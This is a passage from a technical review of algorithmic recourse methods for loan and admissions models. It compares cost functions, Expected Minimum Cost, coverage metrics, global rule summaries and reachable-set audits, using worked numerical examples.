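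Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) offer a more practical reply in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*. Several causal graphs often fit the same data equally well but differ in the direction of some arrows. In their mortgage example, the data fit both a graph in which savings reduce debt and one in which debt prevents saving. The lowest-effort action under each graph fails under the other, but an action that sets both features works under both and takes only slightly more effort. Their method looks for the lowest-effort action that succeeds on every candidate graph or, in a looser version, on a chosen share of them.

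In the income and savings example, this protection requires a larger increase in income. If savings affect income and not the other way round, raising income to 76 leaves savings at 20, and the applicant is 4 short. Raising her income by 20 instead of 16 works under either graph. A plain distance method could have recommended the same increase without a causal model.

Li and colleagues tested both versions on simulated cases, for which they knew the true graph. The hardest tests used chains of 20 features and 20 candidate graphs:

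| Requirement | People given an action (of 1,000) | Actions that really worked |
|---|---|---|
| Works on every candidate graph | 341 | 251 |
| Works on 80% of candidate graphs | 436 | 184 |

The looser rule gave advice to 95 more people but helped 67 fewer, because an action could now fail on four graphs and still be recommended, and the true graph might be one of those four. All 436 actions passed a fresh check against the researchers' fitted models, so a lender without access to the truth would not have noticed a problem.

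The looser rule did better in a simulated loan study with eight candidate graphs, in which applicants couldn't change their savings directly. When an action had to work on all eight graphs, the method found one for only 19 of 1,000 people, and 17 of those actions worked. When four graphs were enough, it found actions for 202 people, and 186 worked. Requiring an action to work on every candidate graph can therefore leave most applicants without advice, and relaxing that requirement helps or harms them depending on which actions they can take.

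This partly answers the objection. The method needs a list of candidate graphs that includes the true one, and it assumes that no unrecorded factor influences several features at once. The number of candidates can also grow exponentially. Li and colleagues measure the effort of an action in their main tests as a straight-line distance, applied only to the features that the person acts on.

### Prices that researchers write by hand

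If neither ranks nor causal graphs can provide the costs, records of what people have done might. *Follow the Herd* (Madaan and Bedathur, 2026) trains a model on histories that follow each person over several years. It sets the cost of a move in proportion to −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that someone in the same position makes that move next, so rarer moves have higher costs. This improves on FACE, which links profiles belonging to different people. However, a common move isn't necessarily an easy one; many people, for example, move into a worse-paid job after a redundancy.

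To test whether the advice really was cheap, however, they needed a second cost to mark it against, and they wrote that one by hand. For applicants to graduate school, the procedure works as follows:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Different tier of university, grade average or gender | 100 each |
| Fewer recommendation letters or less work experience | 100 each |
| Higher score on the GRE, an entrance exam | 10 per step |
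| Better personal statement | 10 per step |
| More letters or more work experience | 0 |

One applicant had no recommendation letters, and the method advised her to get six. This procedure assigns that advice a cost of 0, compared with 10 for moving her exam result from "average" to "good". Finding even three willing referees can be hard, so a cost of 0 may be too low.

The procedure for loan applicants is odder. It assigns a cost of 1 to each year of waiting, 1 to a change of lifestyle and 100 to getting younger. According to a comment in the code, education can't go down, but the line beneath it checks lifestyle. Changing race or sex adds no cost, although Madaan and Bedathur say elsewhere that such changes should have a high cost.

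On the admissions data, the proposed method's advice had an average cost of 10.84, against 87.23 for Wachter's method. No method had access to the costs used for scoring, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But a single forbidden change costs as much as ten steps on the exam, and the competing methods often made such changes, for example to the university a person had already attended. The gap therefore mostly shows that a model trained on people's histories learns what never changes. It is weaker evidence that the model learns which of the possible changes are easy, and the histories were simulated.

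### The same price for everyone

Percentile shifts, causal costs and handwritten lists of costs can give different totals to people who start from different places, but they give the same total to any two people with the same record who make the same change. In the income and savings example, a full-time carer and someone who could take extra shifts whenever she liked would both get a causal score of 16. Budde and colleagues observe that causal methods have generally still used a mathematical distance to stand in for effort. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* rejects a universal cost in favour of each person's own judgement of effort. Yadav and colleagues use percentile shifts only as a starting point for drawing a separate set of costs for each user.

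## The case for a separate cost function for each person

Two people with the same record can face very different obstacles, so a single cost function can't be right for both. Starting from this point, Yadav and colleagues argue that distance, sparsity and diversity are only proxies for whether an applicant would be happy to carry out at least one of the options she receives. They therefore give each person her own cost function and assume that the lender can't see it.

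A lender that doesn't know an applicant's cost function can still offer her a short list of changes, chosen so that at least one has a low cost under almost any plausible cost function. The applicant then picks from the list. She doesn't have to tell the lender about her health or her family, so the method avoids the "privacy disaster" that Barocas and colleagues feared.

The proposal dates from 2021, and a journal published it three years later. In *INSPIRE*, Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2024) kept the objective, the search method and the simulated users, but shifted the emphasis to "feature preferences", meaning the features a person is willing to act on. This is a narrower idea than cost, because two people may both be willing to study, but one may find a degree harder than the other does.

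### A profile and a hidden cost function

This framework represents each user as a pair, *u* = (*x*ᵤ, *C*ᵤ), where *x*ᵤ is the profile the lender has on file and *C*ᵤ is the user's hidden cost function. The cost function consists of one table per feature, with an entry for every move from one value to another. Numerical features take whole-number values so that the tables stay finite.

Each entry is either a number from 0 to 1 or infinity. A move with a cost of 0 takes no effort, a cost of 1 is the hardest that a possible move can be, and infinity means that the person can't make the move at all. Changing race has an infinite cost for everyone, while working more hours might have an infinite cost for a full-time carer and a cost of 0.1 for someone else. The cost of a whole option is the sum over its features:

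Cost(*x*, *x′*; *C*) = Σⱼ *C*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ, *x′*ⱼ)

An option that changes several features can therefore cost more than 1. For a set *S* of options, the framework assumes that a rational person takes the cheapest:

MinCost(*x*, *S*; *C*) = min over *x′* in *S* of Cost(*x*, *x′*; *C*)

The other options have no effect on this figure. A list of one easy change and nine impossible ones scores as well as a list of ten easy changes, although most people would rather receive the second. The formula assumes that the applicant knows her own costs and compares every option correctly. Yadav and colleagues recognise that a longer list takes more work to read. They chose ten options for their main tests because they knew of no study showing how many options people prefer.

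They also require the model to accept at least one profile in the set. Taken literally, this condition is too weak, because the model might reject the lowest-cost option. A lender would want to take the minimum cost over accepted options only.

### Expected Minimum Cost

If the lender knew the applicant's cost function, it could simply search for the set with the lowest MinCost. Since it doesn't, Yadav and colleagues suppose that her cost function comes from some distribution *D* of plausible ones, and they minimise the average. They call this average the Expected Minimum Cost (EMC):

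EMC(*x*, *S*) = E[MinCost(*x*, *S*; *C*)], with *C* drawn from *D*

A program can't average over every possible cost function, so it draws *M* of them and uses those:

EMC(*x*, *S*) ≈ (1/*M*) Σᵢ min over *x′* in *S* of Cost(*x*, *x′*; *C*ᵢ)

In an invented example of what the formula rewards, two rejected applicants have identical records, and the lender has found three profiles that its model would accept. One of these, option B, involves longer working hours, which person 1 can't manage because she is a full-time carer.

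| Option | Distance | Cost to person 1 | Cost to person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.15 | ∞ | 0.3 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A method that minimises distance picks A for both people. Person 2 would find A the hardest of the three options. Person 1 would be better off with C, which is more than three times as far away as A.

Their records are the same, so the lender can't send C to one and B to the other. It has to send both of them the same list. Suppose it regards the two cost functions as equally likely, and counts a person as satisfied if her cheapest option costs less than 0.6:

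| Set | Cheapest for person 1 | Cheapest for person 2 | EMC | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 | neither |
| {A, B} | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | person 2 |
| {A, C} | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | person 1 |
| {B, C} | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 | both |

The best pair, {B, C}, leaves out A, the nearest option. Adding A would keep the EMC at 0.40, because neither person would choose it.

The formula takes the minimum first and then the average. On average, A costs 0.85, C costs 0.60 and B costs infinity, so a lender that ranked the options by average cost would send {A, C} and discard B, even though B is the best option for person 2. Under EMC, an option can be worth including because it suits one kind of person very well, as long as something else on the list suits the rest.

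Infinite costs cause a practical difficulty. If every option on a list is impossible under just one of the 1,000 sampled cost functions, the list's EMC is infinite, however low the costs are under the other 999. A program that has to compare two such lists needs a large finite number in place of infinity, and the choice of number affects the advice. A very high penalty favours lists that give one more kind of person a possible option, while a lower penalty favours lists that make things easier for people who already have one.

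### Drawing plausible costs

EMC needs a supply of cost functions, and no public dataset contains any. Yadav and colleagues invent them with a random procedure, which builds one imagined person at a time:

1. Choose a random subset of the changeable features. These are the ones that this imagined person can edit, and the rest are closed to her.
2. Divide a total preference score of 1 among the chosen features. The program draws the shares *p*ⱼ from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard source of random shares, set so that every possible division is equally likely. A higher share means that she finds the feature easier to change.
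3. Draw a number *α* between 0 and 1. Near 1, she thinks of effort in terms of steps, and near 0, she thinks of it in terms of rank.
4. For each move, calculate a mean cost: *μ* = (1 − *p*ⱼ) × [*α* × step cost + (1 − *α*) × percentile cost].
5. Draw the cost itself from a Beta distribution, which produces numbers between 0 and 1, with mean *μ* and a variance of 0.01.

The step cost rises with the number of stages a person has to pass through. Going from high school to a master's degree takes two stages, because the bachelor's degree comes in between. The percentile cost rises with the share of the population the person overtakes, as in the work of Ustun and colleagues. For a feature with no natural order, such as occupation, the program draws the mean at random and then applies the preference score.

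Take the invented lender from earlier, whose applicant can qualify by working ten more hours a week or by earning a bachelor's degree. On a scale of 80 hours, the extra work has a step cost of 0.125, and suppose that it moves her past 15% of people. The degree is one of three steps, or about 0.33, and suppose that it moves her past 25%. With *α* at 0.5, the means before the preference scores are about 0.14 for the hours and 0.29 for the degree. Two draws of the scores could give these results:

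| Preference for hours | Preference for education | Mean cost of ten hours | Mean cost of a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The first imagined person would rather work, and the second would rather study. A distance measure would have recommended the extra hours to both.

As a side effect, the procedure gives lower costs to people who can change fewer features. The preference scores always add up to 1, so each score is larger when there are fewer of them. With ten editable features, the scores reduce the mean costs by a tenth on average, and with two they reduce them by half. If a person can change only one feature, its score is 1 and the formula makes the mean cost of any change to it zero. A doctorate would therefore have a mean cost of zero for a carer who can't work more hours and can change only her education, though the duties that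 prevent her from working more would probably make studying harder too.

The random noise in the last step is also large compared with the mean costs. Its variance of 0.01 is a standard deviation of 0.1, while the mean costs in the table run from 0.03 to 0.23. The mean cost always rises with the size of a change, but the final cost may not. If a bachelor's degree has a mean cost of 0.20 and a master's 0.25, separate draws would give the master's a lower cost for roughly a third of simulated users. This doesn't contradict Yadav and colleagues, who claim the rising pattern only for the means, but it does give some of their simulated users strange preferences.

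An applicant can replace part of this guesswork by naming the features she is willing to change, scoring them, or supplying a full set of costs.

### Searching for the list

There are far too many possible lists to check one by one, so Yadav and colleagues use Cost-Optimized Local Search (COLS). It starts with a list of random variations on the applicant's profile, each of which changes two features. In each round, it copies every option on the list, changes two features in each copy, and may swap the copies in. It stops after submitting a fixed number of profiles to the lender's model (5,000 in the main experiments).

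COLS doesn't wait for a whole new list that beats the old one. It keeps a table of what each option costs under each sampled cost function, and uses it to estimate the gain from replacing a single old option *p* with a new one *q*:

gain(*p* → *q*) = Σᵢ [cost of *p* − min(cost of *q*, cost of the second-cheapest old option)]

The sum runs over the cost functions under which *p* currently has the lowest cost. If *q* replaces *p*, a person with one of those cost functions will switch to *q* or to her previous second choice, whichever has the lower cost. People with other cost functions lose nothing, because their favourite option is still on the list, and some may prefer *q* to it. A swap with a positive gain therefore lowers the EMC. If no swap has a positive gain, COLS keeps the list as it is, so the EMC never rises.

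The same formula can miss a good swap because it leaves out people who would switch to *q* from another option. Suppose the current list is {A, C} from the example and B turns up as a candidate. C has the lowest cost for both people, so the formula puts the gain from replacing A with B at zero, but that swap would lower the EMC from 0.60 to 0.40. The program would instead replace C with B, which lowers the EMC only to 0.55, and could reach {B, C} later only if C turned up again. This follows from the published pseudocode, whereas the written proof describes a sum over all the sampled cost functions, which would identify the better swap.

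The guarantee also depends on making one swap at a time. The pseudocode can make several swaps from one table of gains, and two swaps that help separately may do harm together if each removes the other's fallback option. A careful program would recalculate the gains after every swap.

Even with perfect calculations, a search that never gets worse can stop short of the best list. Suppose the current list is {W, X}, the candidates are Y and Z, and there are four equally likely cost functions:

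| Option | Cost 1 | Cost 2 | Cost 3 | Cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| X | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Y | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Z | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The current list has an EMC of 0.30, and {Y, Z} has an EMC of 0.10. But swapping any one option raises the EMC to 0.375, because it leaves somebody with no option with a cost below 1, so COLS would keep the current list. Yadav and colleagues also propose P-COLS, which runs several searches from different starting lists and keeps the best result. This makes it less likely, but still possible, that the search ends on a poor list.

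### Counting satisfied people

Once a method has produced a list for everyone, the evaluation brings in the hidden cost functions. The fraction satisfied at a threshold *k*, or FS@k, is the share of people whose cheapest option costs them less than *k*:

FS@k = (number of people *u* with MinCost(*x*ᵤ, *S*ᵤ; *C*ᵤ) < *k*) / (number of people)

Population average cost (PAC) is the mean of the same quantity over the people who have at least one possible option:

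PAC = (1/*n*) Σᵤ MinCost(*x*ᵤ, *S*ᵤ; *C*ᵤ), summed over the *n* people for whom it is finite

Leaving out the people with no possible option keeps the average finite, but a method can then score better by leaving people without one. In the example, a list containing only B has a PAC of 0.3, the lowest of any list, because person 1 drops out of the calculation. The better list {B, C} has a PAC of 0.4. A PAC is therefore hard to interpret without the coverage, the share of people who have a possible option.

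Yadav and colleagues say that minimising a person's lowest cost is equivalent to maximising the chance that she is satisfied. This holds when the lender knows her costs, but the two aims can conflict when it has to average over several cost functions. In the example, at a threshold of 0.75, {A, C} satisfies both people, while {A, B} satisfies only person 2. However, {A, B} has the lower EMC (0.55 against 0.60), because replacing C with B reduces person 2's lowest cost by more than it raises person 1's. A lender that cares mainly about how many people it can satisfy might do better to optimise FS@k directly.

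Their headline results use a generous threshold of 1. The procedure for inventing costs never assigns a cost above 1 to a possible change in a single feature. So almost anyone whose option changes just one feature, and who can make that change, counts as satisfied, even if it costs her 0.95. For such options, FS@1 is nearly the same as coverage and barely reflects how hard the changes are.

### Why variety is not enough

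The idea of offering several different options is older than EMC and has a similar motive. Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen (2023), in *Feasible Recourse Plan via Diverse Interpolation*, say that researchers look for diverse sets to cover the wide range of preferences users may have. Nguyen and colleagues object that existing methods often neglect whether the suggested profiles resemble real ones. Yadav and colleagues object instead that options can differ greatly without any of them having a low cost.

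Suppose the lender adds a fourth option, D, to the list {A}. D would cost either person 0.95, and its profile is at a distance of 3 from A. The diversity term in DiCE, the method of Mothilal and colleagues, gives the pair about 0.94 out of 1. The EMC remains 0.85 because nobody would choose D. DiCE's proximity term might count against D, but it doesn't account for what either person can do.

Conversely, two profiles may look alike in the data but suit different people. For example, one might require ten more hours of work a week, and the other five more hours and a slightly smaller loan. Someone who could manage only five extra hours would need the second, while someone who needed the full loan would want the first. EMC improves when a list includes both, but a diversity score counts them as near-duplicates.

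Lists chosen by EMC are usually somewhat varied, because an option that suits the same people as another adds little. This variety is a by-product of serving more people, and it stops increasing when there is nobody left to serve. In simulations by Yadav and colleagues, the most diverse lists satisfied few users, although those users' costs were generated by the same procedure that EMC uses.

### When costs do not add up

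The framework adds up the costs of separate changes, which is easy to compute but often unrealistic. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* allows one action to change the cost of another. For example, a degree can make a better-paid job easier to get, so adding their separate costs gives too high a total for a person who needs both.

For other combinations, the sum of the separate costs is too low. An applicant may be able to work ten more hours a week or study for a degree in the evenings, but not both at once. Each change has a finite cost for her, so their sum is finite, and no choice of numbers in the tables can represent her situation. The method could recommend both changes together, and the evaluation would count the combination as possible.

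The sum also has the problem that Karimi and colleagues identified in distance measures. It compares the old profile with the new one, so it adds a cost for every feature that differs, including any that changed because something else did. If a raise increases her savings, the sum includes one cost for the raise and another for the savings. Giving each person her own cost function doesn't solve this double counting.

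*Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse* (2023), which lets people state preferences about features, makes the same assumption as Yadav and colleagues. It adds up the costs of individual features "for simplicity". A more realistic cost function would need an entry for each combination of changes. With ten features, there are 45 possible pairs, before counting the different amounts by which each could change.

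### One threshold and one scale

FS@k applies the same cost threshold, *k*, to everybody, but a person who needs a loan to avoid eviction would put up with far more than a homeowner who wants a new kitchen. Yadav and colleagues concede that the threshold varies from person to person, and that what matters is how the cost compares with the value of a favourable decision. They keep *k* fixed because, they argue, a recourse method should look for low-cost options whatever the user's threshold. This is a fair reason to leave *k* out of the search, but it doesn't justify reading FS@k as the share of people who would accept the advice.

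*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) uses a similar limit as a condition on the advice itself, whose cost may not exceed a budget representing the applicant's resources. Even the lowest-cost accepted profile may exceed this budget. The budget is easier to interpret than a satisfaction threshold because some resources, such as money and time, have known units, but it would still have to differ between applicants.

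The costs of different people may also not be comparable. Within one person's tables, 0.6 means harder than 0.3, but 0.6 for one person may not be as hard as 0.6 for another, and EMC, FS@k and PAC all depend on the assumption that it is. Suppose person 2 in the example rated everything at half its former cost: 0.45 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.35 for C. She would still rank the options in the same order. But {A, C} would now have an EMC of 0.425 and {A, B} 0.475, so the ranking of the two lists would reverse, and person 1 would benefit because person 2 had used smaller numbers.

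### An assumed population

The most serious objection is that the distribution of costs is made up. Yadav and colleagues defend theirs as highly flexible. It allows any subset of features to be editable and any mixture of steps and ranks, so it should include almost every plausible cost function. But EMC also depends on how often each cost function occurs. In the example, {A, B} is better than {A, C} with equal weights. If 60% of applicants with this record were like person 1, {A, C} would be better, with an EMC of 0.58 against 0.60.

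Real constraints also tend to occur together. Someone with small children may be unable to work longer hours, study in the evenings or move to another city, all for the same reason. The sampling procedure chooses the editable features at random, so it produces such a person only by chance. It also has no rule that makes a degree harder for a 60-year-old than for a 25-year-old with the same education. Yadav and colleagues accept that real preferences may be more alike than their procedure assumes. They suggest, for instance, that people who want a higher income would often rather change their occupation or education than their working hours or marital status. Their method still performed well when they changed the simulated users' pattern of preferences or mix of steps and ranks, but the users' costs in those tests came from the same formula with altered settings.

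Under the formula, mean costs rise with the size of a change, and each additional change adds to the total, so most simulated users prefer options with few, small changes. EMC-COLS suggested few, small changes on the COMPAS data in *Recourse Bench*, but this may reflect how the researchers invented the costs, so it is weak evidence that distance is a good guide to personal cost.

The alternatives have had little testing either. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) say in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* that nobody had seriously benchmarked the field's cost functions before them. The method in *Follow the Herd* avoids an invented distribution by estimating costs from what people in a similar situation went on to do. But its estimate depends only on a person's recorded situation, so it would again assign the same costs to the carer and the applicant with free evenings.

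## The case for counting how many people are served

A low average cost doesn't help people who can't carry out any of the options they are given, and the average usually excludes them. Supporters of coverage therefore ask how many people a method leaves without a feasible option before they ask what the options cost.

People who are left out can also stay left out, because a lender learns whether people repay only by lending to them. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) points out that people whom a model will never accept can't produce the evidence that would show they are creditworthy. The lender therefore has no new evidence about them when it retrains the model.

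### What coverage counts

Coverage is the share of people who have at least one option of finite cost to them. In the notation of Yadav and colleagues:

Coverage = (number of people *u* with MinCost(*x*ᵤ, *S*ᵤ; *C*ᵤ) < ∞) / (number of people)

Coverage is the fraction satisfied, FS@k, without an upper limit on cost. Suppose a lender tells a full-time carer to work ten more hours a week. Its model would accept the new profile, so the advice counts towards validity, but she can't follow it, so it doesn't count towards coverage. If the lender also suggests a bachelor's degree, which would cost her 0.9, she is covered but not satisfied at a threshold of 0.6. Validity can be much higher than coverage. In one simulation by Yadav and colleagues, 97.9% of DiCE's suggestions were valid, but only 8.3% of users had one they could act on.

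As with the minimum cost, only options that the model accepts should count. Otherwise a method could cover everybody by advising them to change nothing.

Other researchers use the word "coverage" differently. Yadav and colleagues credit the measure to *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020), but that paper counts the people who match the conditions of at least one rule, whether or not the rule's advice works for them. Li and colleagues count the people for whom their search returns an action. Neither count depends on a person's hidden costs.

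### When the lower average is the worse result

Suppose a lender has rejected ten people. Method X finds an option for two of them, at a cost of 0.2 each. Method Y finds the same two options and also finds options for six more people, at a cost of 0.5 each.

| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 20% | 80% |
| Average cost for the people served | 0.2 | 0.425 |
| Average cost for the two people both serve | 0.2 | 0.2 |

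X has less than half the average cost of Y, yet Y would leave six people better off and nobody worse off. Y's average is higher only because it also helps people whose situations are harder.

One remedy is to assign a fixed cost *p* to everyone without an option. The average costs over all ten people are then (0.4 + 8*p*)/10 for X and (3.4 + 2*p*)/10 for Y, so Y has the lower average whenever *p* is above 0.5. That seems reasonable here, but in closer cases the ranking would depend on an arbitrary choice of *p*.

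Comparing costs only for people whom both methods serve avoids this choice. Li and colleagues do this for their strict method, which requires an action to work on every candidate causal graph, and their looser one. In their loan study, the strict method served 19 people at an average cost of 0.29, and the looser one served 202 at 3.03, about ten times as much. That gap came from comparing different people. For the 19 people whom both methods served, the looser method's average cost was 0.20, slightly lower than the strict method's. This small difference is uncertain because the 19 people came from only five of the ten simulated runs.

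The ranking of the two methods also reversed in a larger group. In a simulation with three features, the strict method served 811 people at an average of 5.15, and the looser one served 849 at an average of 5.21. Among the 811 people served by both, the strict method's average was 5.15 and the looser method's was 4.88.

A paired comparison leaves out everyone served by only one method, and they may be the people who most need help. If two methods served entirely different people, there would be nobody to compare. Li and colleagues therefore report coverage as well.

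### One rule for a whole group

A bank deciding whether to use a model may want to know what whole groups of applicants would have to change to be approved. AReS, Rawal and Lakkaraju's method, summarises this in two-level rules. The outer level describes a group, such as foreign workers, and the inner level gives advice, such as "if you have no savings account and want a 36-month loan, open an account and ask for 24 months".

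The program chooses a set of rules from a long list of candidates by maximising a weighted sum:

*λ*₁(*U*₁ − wrong advice) + *λ*₂(people covered) + *λ*₃(*U*₃ − feature costs) + *λ*₄(*U*₄ − size of changes)

The constants *U* keep the terms from going negative. The main experiments capped the summary at 20 rules, 7 conditions per rule and 10 groups to keep it readable.

A rule can apply to a person and still give advice that fails, so Rawal and Lakkaraju also report the share of rejected people who would be accepted after following the advice. On German Credit, this share was 78% for a neural network but only 40% for a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Across their datasets, the share stopped rising once there were about 10 to 15 rules. They also prove an upper limit on the share of people who can get wrong advice if everyone has recourse. With three caps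 on the rules, that limit is just over 81%, so the experiments are much stronger evidence than the guarantee.

Fixed rules create a conflict between coverage and cost because everyone who follows a rule makes the same change. For example, four applicants to the invented lender left education after high school and work 28, 25, 20 and 10 hours a week. Each needs to reach 30 hours.

| Advice | People served | Average hours added by those served |
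|---|---|---|
| Everyone adds 5 hours | 2 of 4 | 5 |
| Everyone adds 10 hours | 3 of 4 | 10 |
| Everyone adds 20 hours | 4 of 4 | 20 |
| Each adds as many as she needs | 4 of 4 | 9.25 |

Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, use the approach in the last row. They give a group one shared direction *δ* and let the distance vary from person to person:

*x′* = *x* + *kδ*

Here *k* is the smallest multiple that gets that person accepted. The program draws many random directions of equal cost, keeps the one that changes the most decisions and then finds each person's *k*. If it needs more directions, it picks those that change the decision for the most additional people. Ley and colleagues define coverage as the share of people whose decision changes.

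They compared the two methods on a neural network that predicts credit-card defaults. One unit of cost is a tenth of a numerical feature's range or one change of category:

| Method | People served | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| AReS | 7.2% | 1.0 |
| Fast AReS, a quicker version by Ley and colleagues | 99.8% | 4.2 |
| GLOBE-CE, one direction | 98.5% | 1.3 |
| GLOBE-CE, three directions | 100% | 1.1 |

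AReS has the lowest average cost but serves almost nobody. Three directions have a slightly higher average cost but serve everyone, and few lenders would hesitate to choose them over AReS.

For categories such as employment status, Ley and colleagues prove that moving further in one direction is the same as adding if-then rules one by one. Their example for German Credit shows who pays for the extra coverage:

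| Rule added | People served so far | Average cost for the new people | Average cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account status, first rule | 33.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Account status, second rule | 36.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Account status, third rule | 81.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Telephone | 83.7% | 1.80 | 1.02 |
| Employment | 93.9% | 1.95 | 1.12 |

The last two rules raise the average cost because they serve people who would otherwise have no option, at almost twice the cost. They don't make anything harder for the 81.2% already served.

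Reporting how many people each rule serves also affects how readers interpret a summary. Ley and colleagues built a model for which most rejected women needed one change and most rejected men needed two. Seven of the eight people who saw AReS's rules thought the advice was biased, but none described the bias correctly. Seven of the eight who saw GLOBE-CE's output, which includes the share of people each rule serves, described it correctly. The groups were small, and all participants had a background in machine learning.

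None of this checks whether a particular person can move in the shared direction, so a full-time carer who can't work longer hours would still count as served by a recommendation to do so.

### Proving that a person has no recourse

Low coverage can result from the search or from the model. On German Credit with XGBoost, a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, GLOBE-CE served 95% of people with one direction but only 83% with three. The three directions could have included the one that served 95%, so the random search probably missed it.

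For linear models, Ustun and colleagues' solver can prove whether a person has any recourse. A linear model that uses only features people can change gives everyone recourse, unless it makes the same decision for everyone. Adding a single unchangeable feature can leave some people without recourse. In their credit-card data, this happened because the model used a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted. They suggest replacing it with one for recent defaults, so that an old default eventually stops counting against people.

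Kothari and colleagues extend such proofs to any type of model by listing a person's reachable set, which contains every profile she could reach under the rules. An auditor then runs the model on each profile. If the model accepts any of them, the person has recourse. If it rejects them all, her prediction is fixed as long as the list is complete, and the method abstains if it is not.

In their small example, a model uses two facts: whether an applicant has applied before and whether she is at least 60. Each can change only from no to yes, so someone for whom both are already true cannot change either. Of the 42 people in that position, 27 defaulted and 15 repaid. The most accurate model rejects all 42, including the 15 who would have repaid, and nothing they do can change its decision.

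A solver builds the list by finding the smallest possible change, adding the resulting profile and repeating the search until it proves that no profiles are left. The number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of features, so the program handles unrelated features separately and combines the results. The list depends on the person and the rules but not on the model, so an auditor can reuse it for every model the lender considers.

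Sometimes the auditor can skip the queries. Suppose 5% of the people in the data who repaid have profiles within an applicant's reach. If the model wrongly rejects only 4% of those who repaid, it must accept some of the profiles within her reach, so she has recourse.

Kothari and colleagues tested three types of model on three credit datasets, one of which, HELOC, covers credit lines secured on people's homes. The table gives the share of rejected people with fixed predictions:

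| Data | Logistic regression (linear) | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 22.2% | 31.3% | 22.3% |
| German Credit | 7.4% | 28.6% | 7.1% |
| GiveMeSomeCredit | 15.6% | 0.2% | 16.5% |

On HELOC, a lender could have left fewer people without recourse by choosing XGBoost over the random forest, with almost no loss of accuracy. On GiveMeSomeCredit, the random forest had far better coverage.

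These figures also set a ceiling for every recourse method. With the linear model on HELOC, 77.8% of rejected people had a way through, and no method can truly serve more. Yet the method of Ustun and colleagues suggested an action to 85.9%:

| Method | People given an action | People given an action that obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ustun and colleagues | 85.9% | 44.8% |
| DiCE | 57.6% | 23.2% |
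| Reachable sets | 77.8% | 77.8% |

The difference consists of loopholes, Kothari and colleagues' term for suggestions that break a rule. The two older methods could enforce rules about one feature at a time, such as "this number can't fall", but not all the rules that link features. For example, someone who adds two years of account history must also become two years older. With only the simple rules enforced, about 99% of people appeared to have recourse. Counting the people who receive advice can therefore favor a method that ignores rules.

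The true number of people without recourse is probably higher than the reachable sets show. Kothari and colleagues used only rules that apply to everyone, so their test would count a carer who can't work longer hours as able to do so. They therefore recommend using the test to flag harmful models, not to certify safe ones. The test also requires discrete features, so they divided amounts such as income into bands.

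### Which single changes work

A person who has recourse still needs to know what to change. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, give each feature *j* a score for how often changing it would reverse the decision:

*μ*ⱼ(*x*) = (accepted profiles reachable by changing *j*) / (all profiles reachable by changing *j*)

In the paper's example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would accept her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because she can't choose to change it.

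A score of 2/3 would be her chance of success only if she picked a new number of loans at random. The score also doesn't measure how hard the change would be. Cheon and colleagues suggest a version that includes cost, but the printed formula adds up the costs of the successful changes. A feature that never works would therefore score 0, below every feature that works at some cost, so choosing the lowest scores would favor useless advice.

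The scores show that a short list of features can offer many people little help. For the linear model on HELOC, 41.0% of rejected people could succeed by changing one feature, 36.8% had to change at least two together, and 22.2% had no recourse. Lenders commonly use SHAP or LIME, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision, to choose the reasons in their refusal notices. When Cheon and colleagues listed the top four features for each person, 77.3% of SHAP's lists and 92.7% of LIME's contained no feature that would reverse the decision if changed alone. When they removed unchangeable features before making the lists, SHAP's figure fell only to 70.3%.

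Cheon and colleagues' method is built to list only features that can reverse the decision, and it gives a list only to the 41.0% of people who can succeed with one change. This helps protect people from false hope, but a perfect score among those who receive a list doesn't measure how well the method serves the other 59%, most of whom do have recourse.

The figures from Cheon and colleagues also show how much fixed predictions depend on the exact model. They match those of Kothari and colleagues for logistic regression and random forests on all three datasets. But for XGBoost on HELOC, Cheon and colleagues found that 53.1% of rejected people had no recourse, compared with 22.3% in the earlier work, most likely because the two teams trained different versions of XGBoost. So a lender would need to test the model it plans to use.

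### Options that are possible but hopeless

A method can raise its coverage by offering people changes that are possible in principle but that hardly anyone would attempt. Suppose method Z serves the same two people as method X at 0.2 each, and gives the other eight an option that costs 5. Its coverage is 100%, which beats Y's 80%. Counting people at several cost limits exposes the problem:

| Method | Cost below 0.3 | Cost below 0.6 | Any finite cost |
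|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Y | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Z | 20% | 20% | 100% |

Ustun and colleagues expected this difficulty. They recommend loose limits on how far each feature can change, so that auditors don't wrongly conclude that recourse is impossible, and they treat high costs as a sign of unrealistic demands. With their maximum percentile shift as the cost measure, an auditor can find each person's lowest-cost action once and then count how many people could succeed without moving any feature by more than 50 percentiles, or 90, or any other limit.

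A cost limit doesn't catch every bad option. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 who could get a loan by changing her income only if it fell by at least 581. Another applicant was using 99% of his available credit and would be accepted at 66% but not at 55%. Most cost functions would treat the pay cut as a fairly small change. A lender could forbid such advice, and if that left the applicant without an option, the lower coverage would be more accurate.

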